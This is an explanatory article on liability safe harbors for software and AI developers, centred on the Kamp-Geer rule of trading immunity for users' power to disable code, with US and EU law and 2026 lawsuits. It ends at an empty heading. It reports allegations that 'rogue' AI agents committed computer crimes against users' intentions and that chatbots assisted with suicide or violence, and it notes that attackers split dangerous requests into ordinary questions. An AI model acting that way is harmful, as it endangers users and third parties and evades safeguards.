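# Liability safe harbors for AI developers who let users disable model capabilities

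## How liability for software and AI models works today

A liability safe harbor limits or removes a company's legal liability if the company meets a stated condition. In 2011 the programmer Poul-Henning Kamp proposed one for software, and in 2014 the security specialist Dan Geer took it up. Under their proposal, a software maker that gives customers source code they can build and lets them disable any part of the program would owe no more than a refund when the program fails. An equivalent rule for artificial intelligence (AI) would protect a model's developer if users could turn off the capabilities they did not want. Nobody appears to have put such a rule into a bill. Most writing on the idea concerns ordinary software, and applying it to AI is an extrapolation.

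The developer trains an AI model and releases it or sells access to it. The deployer uses the model in a product or a workplace. A third party is someone harmed by the model who neither made it nor chose to use it.

How much a developer gains from a safe harbor depends on its baseline liability, meaning what it would owe without one. Makers of ordinary software owe very little. US courts have barely begun to decide what developers of AI models owe, and the European Union's liability rules for these models change on 9 December 2026.

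### The basic legal terms

A tort is a wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue for compensation. In the United States tort law is mostly common law: judges have built it up case by case, and it differs from state to state. Disputes about software usually turn on these ideas:

- Negligence: someone who owes others a duty of reasonable care, fails to take that care and so causes harm must pay for the harm. Example: a company ships an untested update to hospital software, and the update switches off a patient's ventilator.
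- Strict product liability: a manufacturer pays for injuries from a defective product even if it was careful. Example: the software in an infusion pump doubles a dose despite thorough testing, and the pump's maker still owes the patient compensation.
- Defect: a flaw in a product's manufacture, design or warnings that makes it less safe than it should be. Example: a car's lane-keeping program cannot recognise road markings in the rain.
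- Causation: the claimant has to show that the carelessness or the defect led to the harm. Example: a navigation app crashes, but the driver had already fallen asleep, so the app's maker owes nothing for the accident.
- Contractual limits on liability: a customer agrees in advance to give up certain claims or to accept a cap on them. Example: the licence for an accounting program caps the vendor's liability at the purchase price, so a customer who loses a month of invoices gets back only the fee.

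In many US courts, strict liability for a product's design resembles negligence. The courts ask whether the maker could reasonably have chosen a safer design, which is close to asking whether the maker was careful.

The question of duty decides many cases early. A judge normally rules on whether the defendant owed the claimant any duty, while a jury decides whether the defendant took enough care. A company that wins on duty therefore never has to defend its testing or engineering to a jury.

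### Why software makers rarely pay

Some software failures lead to successful tort claims, or at least to claims that courts take seriously. *Software Torts and Software Contracts* (Musser, 2025) cites a heart monitor that malfunctioned and burned a patient's heart, a truck that stalled in an intersection because of a chip in its fuel system, and a baby monitor whose alarm failed before a child died. The family in the baby monitor case lost because South Carolina's highest court found their expert evidence about the software inadequate, but the court accepted that a better-supported claim of defective design could go ahead.

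All of these cases involve a physical injury and a physical device. Most software failures involve neither, and the economic loss rule ordinarily prevents people from suing in negligence for financial losses that come without injury or property damage. When a stranger sues, courts justify the rule on the ground that financial losses spread so widely that a moment's carelessness could bankrupt a company. When a customer sues, they hold that the two sides should have settled the matter in their contract.

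A freestanding program controls no machinery, but it can shut down an office, expose customer records or delete files. These harms usually count as economic loss, so the economic loss rule comes close to giving the program's maker immunity, as Musser puts it. The immunity is not complete because the rule varies by state. In a case about a data breach at the retailer Target, a federal court examined the law of eleven states and found that the rule did not bar the claims outright in six of them.

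Vendors avoid much of the remaining liability through their licences, which commonly disclaim warranties, exclude tort claims or cap damages. Courts routinely enforce these terms, even in standard contracts that the customer had no chance to negotiate. A customer could still sue over an express promise that the program would work, but vendors seldom make one. The Federal Trade Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission have penalised companies for poor security, but these penalties do not compensate the people who lost money.

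In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world and caused losses of about $10 billion. Musser compares this with NotPetya, a Russian-sponsored attack in 2017 that did damage on the same scale after hackers inserted malicious code into the accounting software of a Ukrainian firm, Linkos Group. Most proposals to reform US software liability would cover only vulnerabilities, the flaws that an attacker can exploit. Linkos might then have to pay even though it could hardly have stopped a state-backed attacker, while CrowdStrike would not, even though most commentators think it cut corners. Musser would instead limit who can sue, by having developers owe a professional's duty of care, like that of a lawyer or an accountant, to customers and others in a near-contractual relationship with them.

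None of these barriers fully applies to a physically injured third party. A pedestrian knocked down by a delivery robot has not signed a licence, and a broken leg is not an economic loss. A rule that limits liability to a refund would also give the pedestrian nothing, because they did not buy anything.

### A safe harbor that already works

US copyright law has contained a safe harbor for websites since 1998. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a site that stores its users' files owes no damages when one of them uploads a pirated film, provided that the site:

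- did not know about the infringement;
- removes the film promptly once the copyright owner reports it;
- closes the accounts of people who infringe repeatedly.

The Act sets further conditions, and a court can still order the site to block material. A site that ignores reports loses the protection and faces an ordinary copyright claim. The arrangement works partly because outsiders can check whether a site met the central condition by looking at the date of a report and whether the file was removed afterwards.

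The US government's 2023 cybersecurity strategy called for new software liability rules with safe harbors. In *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, reported that only a small minority of the people and groups who commented on how to hold AI companies accountable discussed safe harbors. Some doubted that AI companies should have one for harms their systems cause. There was more support for protecting researchers who test those systems in good faith.

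### Weights, training and who controls the model

An AI model is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Its weights are the numbers that determine the output for each input, and a large language model has billions of them. The developer starts with random weights, and a computer, rather than a person, adjusts them slightly, over and over, as the model works through examples.

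Pretraining is the first and largest round of training. The model practises predicting what comes next in an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of data, for instance to make the model answer questions politely or summarise medical notes. Ramakrishnan points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that older AI systems might drive a car or diagnose a disease, while today's more general models can write software, do research and deal with customers.

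Disabling one of these abilities is much harder in a model's weights than in source code. A programmer can read source code and often find the part that performs a given function, but weights are unlabeled, so a developer cannot find the ones that hold its model's knowledge of chemistry just by looking through them.

Control of the weights depends on how the developer releases the model. A hosted model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, stays on its provider's computers, and customers send it requests over a network. The provider can filter requests, watch for misuse, and alter or withdraw the model, while a deployer can change only the settings the provider offers. An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama, is one that anyone can download, run and fine-tune. Its deployers have far more freedom to change it, and the developer cannot see what they do with it or take it back.

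How a model is released may also affect which law applies. Ramakrishnan counts open-source release and a developer's internal use of a model among the situations that test the limits of US product liability.

### The United States in late 2026

Regulation of AI models before their release remains weak in the United States, so the country relies heavily on tort law to control their risks. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence suits general-purpose systems better than strict liability, partly because it takes better account of the benefits they bring to others. He proposes that courts strengthen negligence law in two ways. Developers would owe a duty to prevent some economic and emotional injuries where a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would. Claimants could also reach a jury without further proof of carelessness if they showed such behavior or a clear failure to perform safely. Both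 changes would expose developers to more liability and so make a safe harbor more valuable. He also warns that the prospect of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing their models' risks.

Several of the first cases concern chatbots and suicide. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a companion chatbot after her teenage son's death. A federal court in Florida let most of her claims proceed in 2025 and treated the app as a product for claims about its design. The parents of another teenager, Adam Raine, sued OpenAI in California the same year.

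The number of suits then grew quickly. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts thirteen in two days of October 2026. Eight came from the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia, who filed separately but in coordination. Florida had already sued in June. The eight states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, especially to parents, while its products encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and assisted with violence or suicide. The complaints also cover "rogue" agents, AI systems that commit computer crimes against their users' intentions, and Iowa added a separate count about how OpenAI tests its agents.

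Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* explains that these state cases rest on laws against unfair and deceptive trade practices. They are largely about what OpenAI told the public, so a safe harbor that only limited compensation for accidents might not affect them. California's attorney general followed with a lawsuit in November. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the suit accuses the company of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public.

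Private claimants rely more on negligence. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents many of them, announced three new cases in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. In another suit that month, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive. They call this practising medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

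In a suit over harm to third parties, the claimant alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to warn anyone. If the judge agrees that OpenAI had no duty, no jury will consider whether the company took reasonable care.

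The ChatGPT cases mostly don't address how to divide liability between a model's developer and a separate deployer, because OpenAI both developed the model and ran the service. Liability is harder to assign when a bank or an airline builds its own product on someone else's model, since both companies influence what the model does. Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found few precedents on who pays in such a case, or on how careful a developer has to be.

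Anthropic told the NTIA that making developers solely responsible for all potential harms could hinder progress in AI. Salesforce, which sells general-purpose AI tools to businesses, argued that customers decide how to use the tools and should be responsible for those decisions. That argument is much more persuasive if customers can find out what a tool can do and switch off the risky parts.

The Trump administration has chosen to rely on existing law. Eastland reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, say existing liability laws would work better than new rules. The president has said that the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand. On 9 October his AI task force warned developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy the harm, but it did not specify the consequences for failing to do so. Some lawyers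 doubt that current cybersecurity and product liability law is strong enough for this approach. The policy also makes any safe harbor more consequential, because if lawsuits are the main check on developers, exempting them from lawsuits leaves few other checks. Legislatures have begun to consider and pass bills on AI liability, which could change the legal position.

### The European Union from 9 December 2026

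European law is about to become considerably stricter for software. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985. It makes manufacturers liable without fault for damage from defective products, and it counts software as a product. The new rules apply to products first marketed on or after 9 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December 2026", which the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed to "after 8 December". Member states implement the Directive through their own laws, and Germany's covers apps, software and AI systems from 9 December, according to Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026).

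The EU Directive covers software whether it sits on the customer's device or runs in the cloud, so hosted models fall within its scope. According to its introductory recitals, providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public can expect, and courts must consider any ability it has to keep learning after release.

Claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but they get help that the family in the South Carolina baby monitor case did not have. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court must presume it unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

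The Directive covers:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work;
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use professionally.

Under the Directive, only individuals can claim, and they cannot claim for pure economic loss alone. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves losses caused by its AI agent with the customer. The Directive does not change that, because it covers harm to people rather than lost money. However, a company that sells an agent under its own brand takes on a manufacturer's liability for injuries, even if another company developed the underlying model. Someone who substantially modifies a product and puts it back on the market can become liable in the same way.

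The European Commission also proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament were still arguing about the withdrawal in October 2026. Socialists and Greens want new liability rules, while the centre-right considers the existing AI Act sufficient.

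The Product Liability Directive exempts free and open-source software only if it is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that gives software away as part of its business is still acting commercially, and so is one that takes users' personal data in exchange, unless it uses the data solely to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. If a manufacturer builds exempt software into a commercial product, the manufacturer is liable for the software's defects, not the volunteers who wrote it.

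Developers of open-weight models may not be able to rely on this exemption. The recitals describe software whose source code is open and which anyone may use, modify and redistribute. It is unclear whether a model with downloadable weights would qualify if its training data is secret or its licence forbids certain uses. Large companies that release weights to attract customers would probably fail the commercial test anyway.

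The Directive also restricts what a safe harbor could do in Europe. Neither a contract nor national law may limit or exclude a manufacturer's liability to the injured person, and member states may not adopt rules more lenient than the Directive's. A government could offer AI developers a refund-only rule for claims outside the Directive, such as a business customer's lost profits. To extend the same protection to injuries, the Union would have to amend the Directive.

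## The software proposal to trade immunity for the power to disable code

Poul-Henning Kamp, a Danish programmer who helped develop the FreeBSD operating system, published the software proposal in the magazine ACM Queue in September 2011. Dan Geer repeated it in August 2014 at Black Hat, a computer security conference, as one of ten policy ideas in his talk *Cybersecurity as Realpolitik*. He called it a strawman, meaning a draft for others to criticize.

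Geer complained that users could not see whether they needed to protect themselves from a program, and had no recourse when it harmed them. Under the proposal, a software maker would have to either pay for the damage its product caused or give users the means to protect themselves.

### The three clauses

Geer numbers the clauses from zero:

- Clause 0 leaves deliberate harm to the criminal law. The other two clauses deal only with damage that the maker did not intend.
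- Clause 1 limits the maker's liability to a refund if it delivers complete, buildable source code and a licence that lets the customer disable any function or any piece of code.
- Clause 2 makes every other maker liable for whatever damage its software causes when people use it normally.

Source code is the text that programmers write, and it is buildable if the customer can turn it into a working program. The bargain in clause 1 is the Kamp-Geer rule, and the customer's right to turn off parts of the program is its disabling condition.

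In December 2011, the engineer Jack Ganssle argued in *Software Liability Laws* that a company with a sloppy development process has chosen to use it, just as a doctor who ignores years of medical advances has made a choice. A court might therefore treat the resulting bugs as intentional under clause 0. Careless companies would then lose the protection of clause 1, which is meant to cover carelessness. Geer's commentary mostly answers this objection by listing sloppy coding, insufficient testing, cost cutting and incompetence among the unintentional causes of damage. Clause 0 itself doesn't contain the list, so a statute would have to include it.

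### What the maker gives up and what it keeps

The proposal deliberately limits customers to disabling code. A customer could remove the part of a photo editor that sends usage data to its maker, but would have no right to rewrite the editor or add features to it. The maker keeps its other copyrights, and its licence can still forbid copying, require confidentiality or restrict the program to particular hardware. The maker would lose much more from a right to modify the program, because customers could then develop the product themselves.

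The source code must come with a bill of materials, which states where each component came from. Geer compares it to the ingredients list on processed food. Modern programs contain a lot of code from other companies, and a customer who distrusts one supplier needs to know which parts that supplier wrote.

The maker's liability is limited once the customer receives the source code, even if the customer never reads it. A rule that depended on reading would be hard to apply, because a maker cannot know what its customers have read.

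Free and open-source software would easily qualify for clause 1. Without that protection, liability could hurt volunteers and small firms most. Zalewski (2014) warned in *The monetization of information insecurity* that large companies would probably treat damages as a cost of doing business, while open-source projects and young companies would be at a distinct disadvantage. Geer would still require open-source projects to be clear about how much care they had taken, and to keep the code and the tools for building it available indefinitely.

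Fairness is also an argument for treating open code differently. According to The New Republic, open-source users get "both the cake and the recipe", so they are responsible for what they run and should not recover damages. That reasoning fits clause 1 less well, because customers under clause 1 may only switch off parts of the code, while open-source users may repair it.

Most commercial software in 2014 would have fallen under clause 2, so Geer allowed a transition period of no more than five years for companies to improve their products or prepare to release their source code. He expected nasty surprises when outsiders saw how badly some of that code was written.

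### Why clause 1 needs clause 2

Immunity gives a company little reason to change its software if the company already has almost no liability. In 2021, Kamp complained in ACM Queue that a software vendor's entire liability was to replace an unreadable CD. More than 200 companies had just lost the use of their computers because extortionists found a security hole in a little-known program.

Suppose a payroll program costs $200, and a bug in it destroys the records of 100 customers, who lose $50,000 each, or $5 million in total. Under a typical licence today, the maker owes at most the purchase price, which is $20,000 for all 100 customers. Under clause 1 it would also owe $20,000, so it would gain nothing by publishing its source code.

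If clause 2 were in force, the same maker would owe $5 million unless it qualified for the safe harbor in clause 1, which would save it $4.98 million. In general, the safe harbor is worth the baseline liability minus the refunds. A maker will accept the bargain if it expects to save more than it would lose by letting customers see its code and disable parts of it. A maker that prefers secrecy can stay under clause 2, where it has a strong reason to test its software properly.

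Clause 2 would also have to override the licence terms that now cap or exclude damages, or makers could use such terms to escape it. The New Republic makes this point about software liability in general, citing a committee of Britain's House of Lords that recommended in 2007 holding negligent vendors liable regardless of their licence terms.

The clause covers "whatever damage" the software causes, so it would apply to CrowdStrike's faulty update, unlike most of the proposals reviewed in *The Problem of Liability Overexposure for Software* (Musser, 2025). The clause also sets no upper limit on liability. One reader in 2011 asked how much the maker of a $10 media player would owe if it caused a bank worker to lose $250,000. The proposal leaves such questions to legislatures and courts. Later reformers have not concentrated on them either. Musser found that they had focused mostly on what should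 trigger liability or qualify for a safe harbor.

### The USB-key example

Geer illustrates normal use with a sales visit. A salesperson from a company's long-standing vendor brings new product documentation on a USB key. An employee plugs the key into a computer and copies the files. Nothing about this is unusual, so it should never:

- add the computer to a botnet, a network of machines that criminals control remotely;
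- send the company's credit card number to strangers;
- copy the company's design documents to the vendor.

Geer says the computer's operating system is defective if any of these things happens. Its maker would be liable under clause 2 for the customer's losses, even though somebody else put the malicious program on the key. That person might also face criminal charges.

The result changes if the operating system came under clause 1. Suppose the attack relied on a feature that automatically runs programs from USB keys. Because the customer had the source code and could have disabled the feature, the maker owes only the price of the operating system, whether or not anyone at the company knew about the feature. Nobody pays for the stolen designs. The customer is better off under clause 1 only if somebody found the dangerous feature and turned it off before the salesperson arrived.

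### Can customers use the power to disable?

The security expert Bruce Schneier quoted Kamp's clauses in a September 2011 blog post, *An Interesting Software Liability Proposal*, and called them worth thinking about. Many of the main objections, and some good replies, appeared in the comments on the post.

An obvious problem is that most people cannot read source code. Ganssle adds that even engineers lack the time and tools to check the millions of lines of code around them. He could not test his blood pressure pills for purity even if the drug company Novartis gave him the formula and a mass spectrometer, and printing the formula on the leaflet would not excuse the company for a bad batch.

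Several commenters replied that customers could hire someone, as car owners hire mechanics. A company called Cygnus had already built a business on supporting free software. This answer is reasonable for a bank or a hospital but weaker for small companies. Kamp wrote in 2021 that most organisations hire their first part-time computer person before they have 20 employees, and that this person is often incompetent. Danish law regulated 129 occupations, including plumbing and running a pet shop, but none in computing. Kamp still wanted product liability for software, and now also wanted professional liability for computer engineers.

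Hiring an expert does not help people who never had the code. Ganssle imagines a hybrid car that comes with its source code on a disk. A software error makes the brakes fail, killing five people. Geer's text has no exception for injuries, so read literally, it limits what the manufacturer owes to the price of the car. A legislature could limit clause 1 to the customer's own financial losses, which would remove the worst results but also make the safe harbor less valuable to makers of cars and medical devices.

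Even a skilled customer may be unable to remove one part of a program without breaking others. Schneier's commenters pointed out that the functions of a complex program depend on one another, and that one change to a large product can require hundreds of thousands of tests. Customers don't have those tests. The maker's support staff would also struggle to help someone running a version that nobody else has. Some devices run only programs that carry the manufacturer's digital signature, so a customer could build a reduced version that the device won't run.

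The law could solve the signature problem by requiring the maker to sign the reduced version or to use hardware that doesn't demand a signature. As for the tangle of functions, one commenter thought the rule would encourage better design. Programs built from plug-ins or clearly separated modules are easier to remove parts from, and building them this way also prevents some bugs. Another said that for 16 years his company had shipped a single installer for every edition of its product, with the licence determining which features worked. His example shows that a maker can separate the features it has planned to sell separately, but not that customers can remove any piece they choose, as clause 1 requires.

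The power to disable code also doesn't let customers repair a part they need. If the code that receives data from the internet has a flaw, the customer can either turn off the program's internet connection, which makes most programs useless, or leave the flaw in place. Correcting the faulty line would be a modification, and clause 1 gives no right to modify. The only replies are that a maker may choose to allow repairs, and that a customer who knows about the flaw can at least stop using the program.

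Elsewhere in the same talk, Geer describes a similar difficulty with encryption. When an encryption method becomes unsafe, the security benefit comes from turning it off. But users can do that only if the designers built a second method into both ends of the connection from the start. The power to disable is therefore most useful for optional features and for functions that have a substitute.

A cynical maker might try to qualify with a token switch. One of Schneier's commenters suggested adding an annoying feature that every user would disable, and another proposed a single setting that turned the whole product on or off. Neither would satisfy clause 1, which requires the maker to give customers the complete source code and let them decide what to disable. The strict wording matters because these tricks would work against a looser rule that only required some features to be optional, but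 it also makes the condition harder for honest companies to meet.

The rule is hard to apply to programs that run on the maker's own computers. A commenter asked whether a website's owner would have to hand over its server and database code. Another replied that anyone who charges for an online service should face the same liability as a company that sells software. By that standard, clause 2 would cover most online services unless they gave customers the code and a way to run a reduced version.

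### Is clause 2 too harsh?

Clause 2 depends on the meaning of "normal use". One of Schneier's commenters predicted that a maker would define it narrowly, for instance as use on one exact configuration with no other software and no outside connection. Hardly any customer would then be using the program normally. But another commenter explained that juries regularly decide whether someone used a product normally, and that the manufacturer's definition is only part of the evidence.

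Even when a customer has used a program normally, it can be hard to establish what caused the damage. Marian Kechlibar, a co-owner of a software company, wrote that the company had produced about two million lines of code for the Symbian phone system, and that about half of the serious bugs in its released products came from the operating system or the hardware. Someone replied that the operating system's maker should pay for those. Kechlibar answered that proving it in court would ruin a small firm. Clause 1 protects such a firm, but only if it is willing and able to release all its source code, including any components bought from others.

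The law professor James Grimmelmann raised a more basic legal objection. Kamp wrote that makers under clause 2 would face the same liability as manufacturers of cars, blenders, chainsaws and hot coffee. But those manufacturers pay only if their product is defective, and clause 2 does not mention a defect. If a word processor lost one document in ten million, and preventing this would cost far more than the documents are worth, a court applying product law would probably find no defect. The maker would still have to pay under clause 2.

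Kamp and Geer may not have intended this. Geer's commentary refers to "normal product liability", and his USB example concludes that the operating system is defective. Adding the word "defective" to clause 2 would answer Grimmelmann, but it would also reduce what makers owe under that clause and so make clause 1 less valuable to them. In the payroll example, if a court would find a defect only half the time, the maker's expected liability falls from $5 million to $2.5 million. Releasing the source code would then have to cost the company less to be worthwhile.

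Kamp replied in the same comments, accepting that much hard "border-drawing" remained but saying he thought legislators, lawyers, judges and juries could do it. His main point was that a country could impose liability on software makers and still leave them ways to stay in business.

Wheeler (2014), in *Re: Thoughts on Shellshock and beyond*, was sceptical of Geer's list, though he agreed that the existing system could be better. He wrote that liability would mostly enrich lawyers unless people first agreed on which failures were bad enough to justify a lawsuit.

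### Dempsey's alternative

In early 2024 Jim Dempsey, who teaches at the law school of the University of California, Berkeley, tried to define those failures. The plan in Dempsey's *Standards for Software Liability* has a safe harbor, but makers would earn it by developing software carefully, whether or not customers could see the code or disable any of it. Resilient Cyber's *Software*, a newsletter article about the paper, describes three levels:

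- A minimum standard lists well-known flaws that no product should have. A maker is liable if one of them causes damage.
- For flaws above that minimum, courts ask whether the product was defective, as they do with other products.
- A safe harbor protects makers from liability for flaws that are hard to detect, provided that they followed an approved development process.

Dempsey suggests drawing the approved process from existing guides such as the Secure Software Development Framework, published by the US standards agency NIST. He does not rely on them for the minimum standard, because a company can follow every recommended practice and still ship an unsafe product.

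The two proposals can give opposite results. Suppose a company sells internet routers that all have the same default password. Under the Kamp-Geer rule, it would owe only refunds if it supplied the source code and the right to disable any part. Under Dempsey's plan, it would probably be liable, because default passwords are among the practices he would consider for the minimum standard. Now suppose a closed-source program has a subtle flaw that the best available testing missed. Under Kamp and Geer's clause 2, its maker would pay for the damage. Dempsey's plan would protect the maker if it had followed the approved process, even though customers could neither inspect the program nor disable the faulty part.

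The Kamp-Geer condition is easier to check than a development process. An expert can build the delivered source code and see whether the program runs, while checking a process requires examining the company's records. Bambauer and Teplinsky (2024), in *Standards of Care and Safe Harbors in Software Liability*, describe options ranging from a company's own declaration to government certification, and warn that thorough certification can become too expensive. However, a maker can meet the Kamp-Geer condition with terrible code, and its only reasons to improve that code are competition and the embarrassment of having outsiders read it.

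A safe harbor based on process has a different weakness. Hamin, Brackett and Herr (2024) note in *Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate* that it gives a company no legal reason to do more than the listed practices. The approach is still popular. Of the 123 works on software liability in their survey, 47 mentioned standards for secure development and 34 endorsed them as part of a liability system. The sample was not representative, but it suggests that reformers have paid much more attention to how companies write software than to what customers can switch off.

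Schneier liked Dempsey's plan. In *On Software Liabilities*, he argued that courts already divide responsibility for car accidents and food poisoning among several parties, and could do the same for software flaws. Jeff Williams, who helped create a widely used list of common web security flaws, thought the minimum standard was unworkable because every type of flaw has some instances that are obvious and others that are extremely hard to find. *Shields Up For Software* (Bambauer and Teplinsky, 2023) had proposed a similar combination of a safe harbor and an "inverse safe harbor", which would make companies automatically liable for the worst practices.

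### What became of the US plans

Washington's plans also tied protection to the maker's conduct. In March 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a group of lawmakers and outside experts, recommended that companies selling finished software and hardware be liable when attackers exploit known flaws that the companies have not patched. The Biden administration went further in its cybersecurity strategy of March 2023. *Software Liability* (2025), on DSHR's Blog, quotes its promise to work with Congress on a law that would:

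- stop software makers with market power from disclaiming all liability in their contracts;
- set higher standards of care for software in certain high-risk situations;
- protect companies that develop and maintain their products securely.

Restricting contractual disclaimers would have partly achieved the aim of clause 2, by exposing makers to liability they would want to avoid. By October 2024 the government had carried out nearly all of the Commission's proposals, but it had made little progress on liability. Experts could not agree on how secure software had to be. The software industry argued that liability would distract companies from improving security, and that customers could negotiate better terms. The second claim is implausible, according to the blog and the experts it quotes, because few customers have leverage over a company like Microsoft.

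Some security specialists also opposed the plan. Lipner (2024), in *Incentives for Improving Software Security*, agreed that users were badly placed to bear the liability but called lawsuits the wrong remedy. He preferred requiring companies to disclose how they develop their software.

The Trump administration abandoned the idea. Its March 2026 cybersecurity strategy has about three pages of substance, compared with roughly 34 in the 2023 strategy. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Analyzing "President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America"* (2026), it does not discuss new regulations or increased liability for American companies. The administration had already reversed a plan for stricter security requirements on companies that sell software to the federal government. Mayer Brown (2026) describes the strategy as a departure from the earlier effort to shift liability toward developers.

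American software makers therefore still have little to gain from an offer of immunity. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive comes closer to clause 2, but unlike Kamp and Geer's clause, it lets a maker escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available when the product went on sale.

Britain may follow, as the government promised in its budget of 28 October 2026 to consult in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches. *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* (Martin, 2026) links the promise to alarm about the cost of attacks, including one on Jaguar Land Rover that cost the economy an estimated £1.9 billion. Ministers have not said whether they want to let victims sue, impose statutory duties on vendors, or do both.

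## The same bargain applied to AI models, premise by premise

Neither Kamp nor Geer appears to have extended their rule to AI. Kamp's 2021 column in ACM Queue does not mention AI. Geer came closer in a late 2024 interview, The Cipher Brief's *An Exclusive Chat with Cyber Legend Dan Geer*, where he contrasted ordinary software, where "you turn it off, it goes off", with generative AI, which is random at every level. He said removing the randomness would also remove the value people expect from it. He still objected to licences that tell customers "It's not our fault", but he did not say whether a right to disable parts of a model would be a fair substitute for liability.

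Anyone offering AI developers the same bargain would have to decide what counts as source code, functionality, a licensee and a refund.

### Translating the terms

Customers under the Kamp-Geer rule use source code to see what a program does, to take parts out and to build a working program from the rest. No single component of a model serves all of these purposes:

- Weights: anyone who has them can run and alter the model, but cannot easily read what it knows.
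- Training code: programmers can read it, but it describes how the model learned and says little about what it learned.
- Training data: this shows what the model studied. A customer could in principle delete the virology papers and train the model again. However, Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls the cost of training a second version of a leading model prohibitive even for its developer.

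Geer seems to regard the data as the nearest equivalent to source code. He told The Cipher Brief that "we no longer have source code, but rather, we have source data", and that he was writing an essay on the implications. A rule requiring developers to hand over their data would meet strong resistance. *Why the Data Ocean Is Being Sectioned Off* (McGraw, Geer and Figueroa, 2024) describes how companies are restricting access to collections that once came from the open internet. Existing definitions also don't settle whether open-source AI must include the data. Crowell & Moring's *Artificial Intelligence and Open Source Data and Software* (2025) defines it by its freely available source code, model parameters and "related components", which may or may not include the data.

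A bill of materials is easier to apply to AI models. *Position* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues, 2025) explores how publishers could digitally sign their models and prove facts about the datasets used to build them. A deployer could then check where a model came from, though not what it can do. Inspecting a model's weights may also become easier. According to Fowler, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can work out what a network does from its raw weights alone. That research covers small networks, such as ones that play games, so it does not yet help a hospital inspect a large language model.

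A hosted model would fail a strict version of the rule, because the customer never receives the weights. A looser version could accept a settings page instead, but the customer would have to trust that the settings worked. In his 2014 talk, Geer made a related suggestion that internet providers choose either to inspect the traffic they carry and answer for harmful content, or to carry everything without inspecting it and keep their legal protection. By that reasoning, an AI provider that reads its customers' requests and can block them has a weak claim to immunity.

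Functionality could mean a feature, such as a button that summarises a document, or a tool the model uses, such as access to email. Both are ordinary software around the model, so clause 1 applies to them almost unchanged. If a deployer deletes the code that connects a model to email, the model cannot send email. The difficult cases involve capabilities held in the weights, such as the ability to calculate a drug dose.

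Clause 1 lets the customer choose what to cut, but with a model the developer usually has to decide in advance what can be cut. In experiments Anthropic describes, researchers chose four subjects before training and gave each one a removable module. The resulting model has 16 possible configurations, but a customer can't remove a fifth subject. Each extra module doubles the number of configurations, so ten modules would produce 1,024, far more than a developer could test thoroughly.

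The boundaries are hard to define. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of someone asking which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might need the answer, and so might someone trying to make a virus evade the immune system. Attackers can also split an obviously dangerous request into a series of ordinary technical questions like this one. Disabling all of virology would therefore block useful work, and disabling only "dangerous virology" would require detecting the user's intentions.

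The licensee in the software proposal is one customer who runs the program, can disable it and suffers the loss. An AI product often involves a longer chain. A developer may supply a software vendor, which supplies a clinic, where a nurse types the question. Wybitul would have the provider keep control and open advanced virology only to users with suitable credentials, such as a confirmed post at a research institution.

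In a passage from *AI and Liability* that Willison (2026) quotes, Schneier and Sanders (2026) support putting responsibility on the deployer, arguing that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. They were discussing a German ruling that held Google liable for errors in its AI summaries. If deployers are responsible for the results, it makes sense for them to control whether a capability is disabled. A statute would also have to make vendors pass that control on to them, or a developer could claim immunity because of a setting that the clinic never saw.

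Even the size of the refund is unclear. A provider that charges for each request might refund a year's fees or only the price of the one bad answer, which could be a fraction of a cent. Users of a free open-weight model paid nothing, so limiting liability to a refund gives the developer complete immunity. Geer accepted that result for free software. *Tainted Source Code* (Choi, 2025) explains that open-source software has long avoided tort liability, partly because its contributors are often unpaid, scattered and anonymous. These reasons hardly apply when a single large company releases a model for commercial purposes. A legislature could set a minimum payment instead, but the developer would then owe more than a refund.

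### A clinic and a malicious downloader

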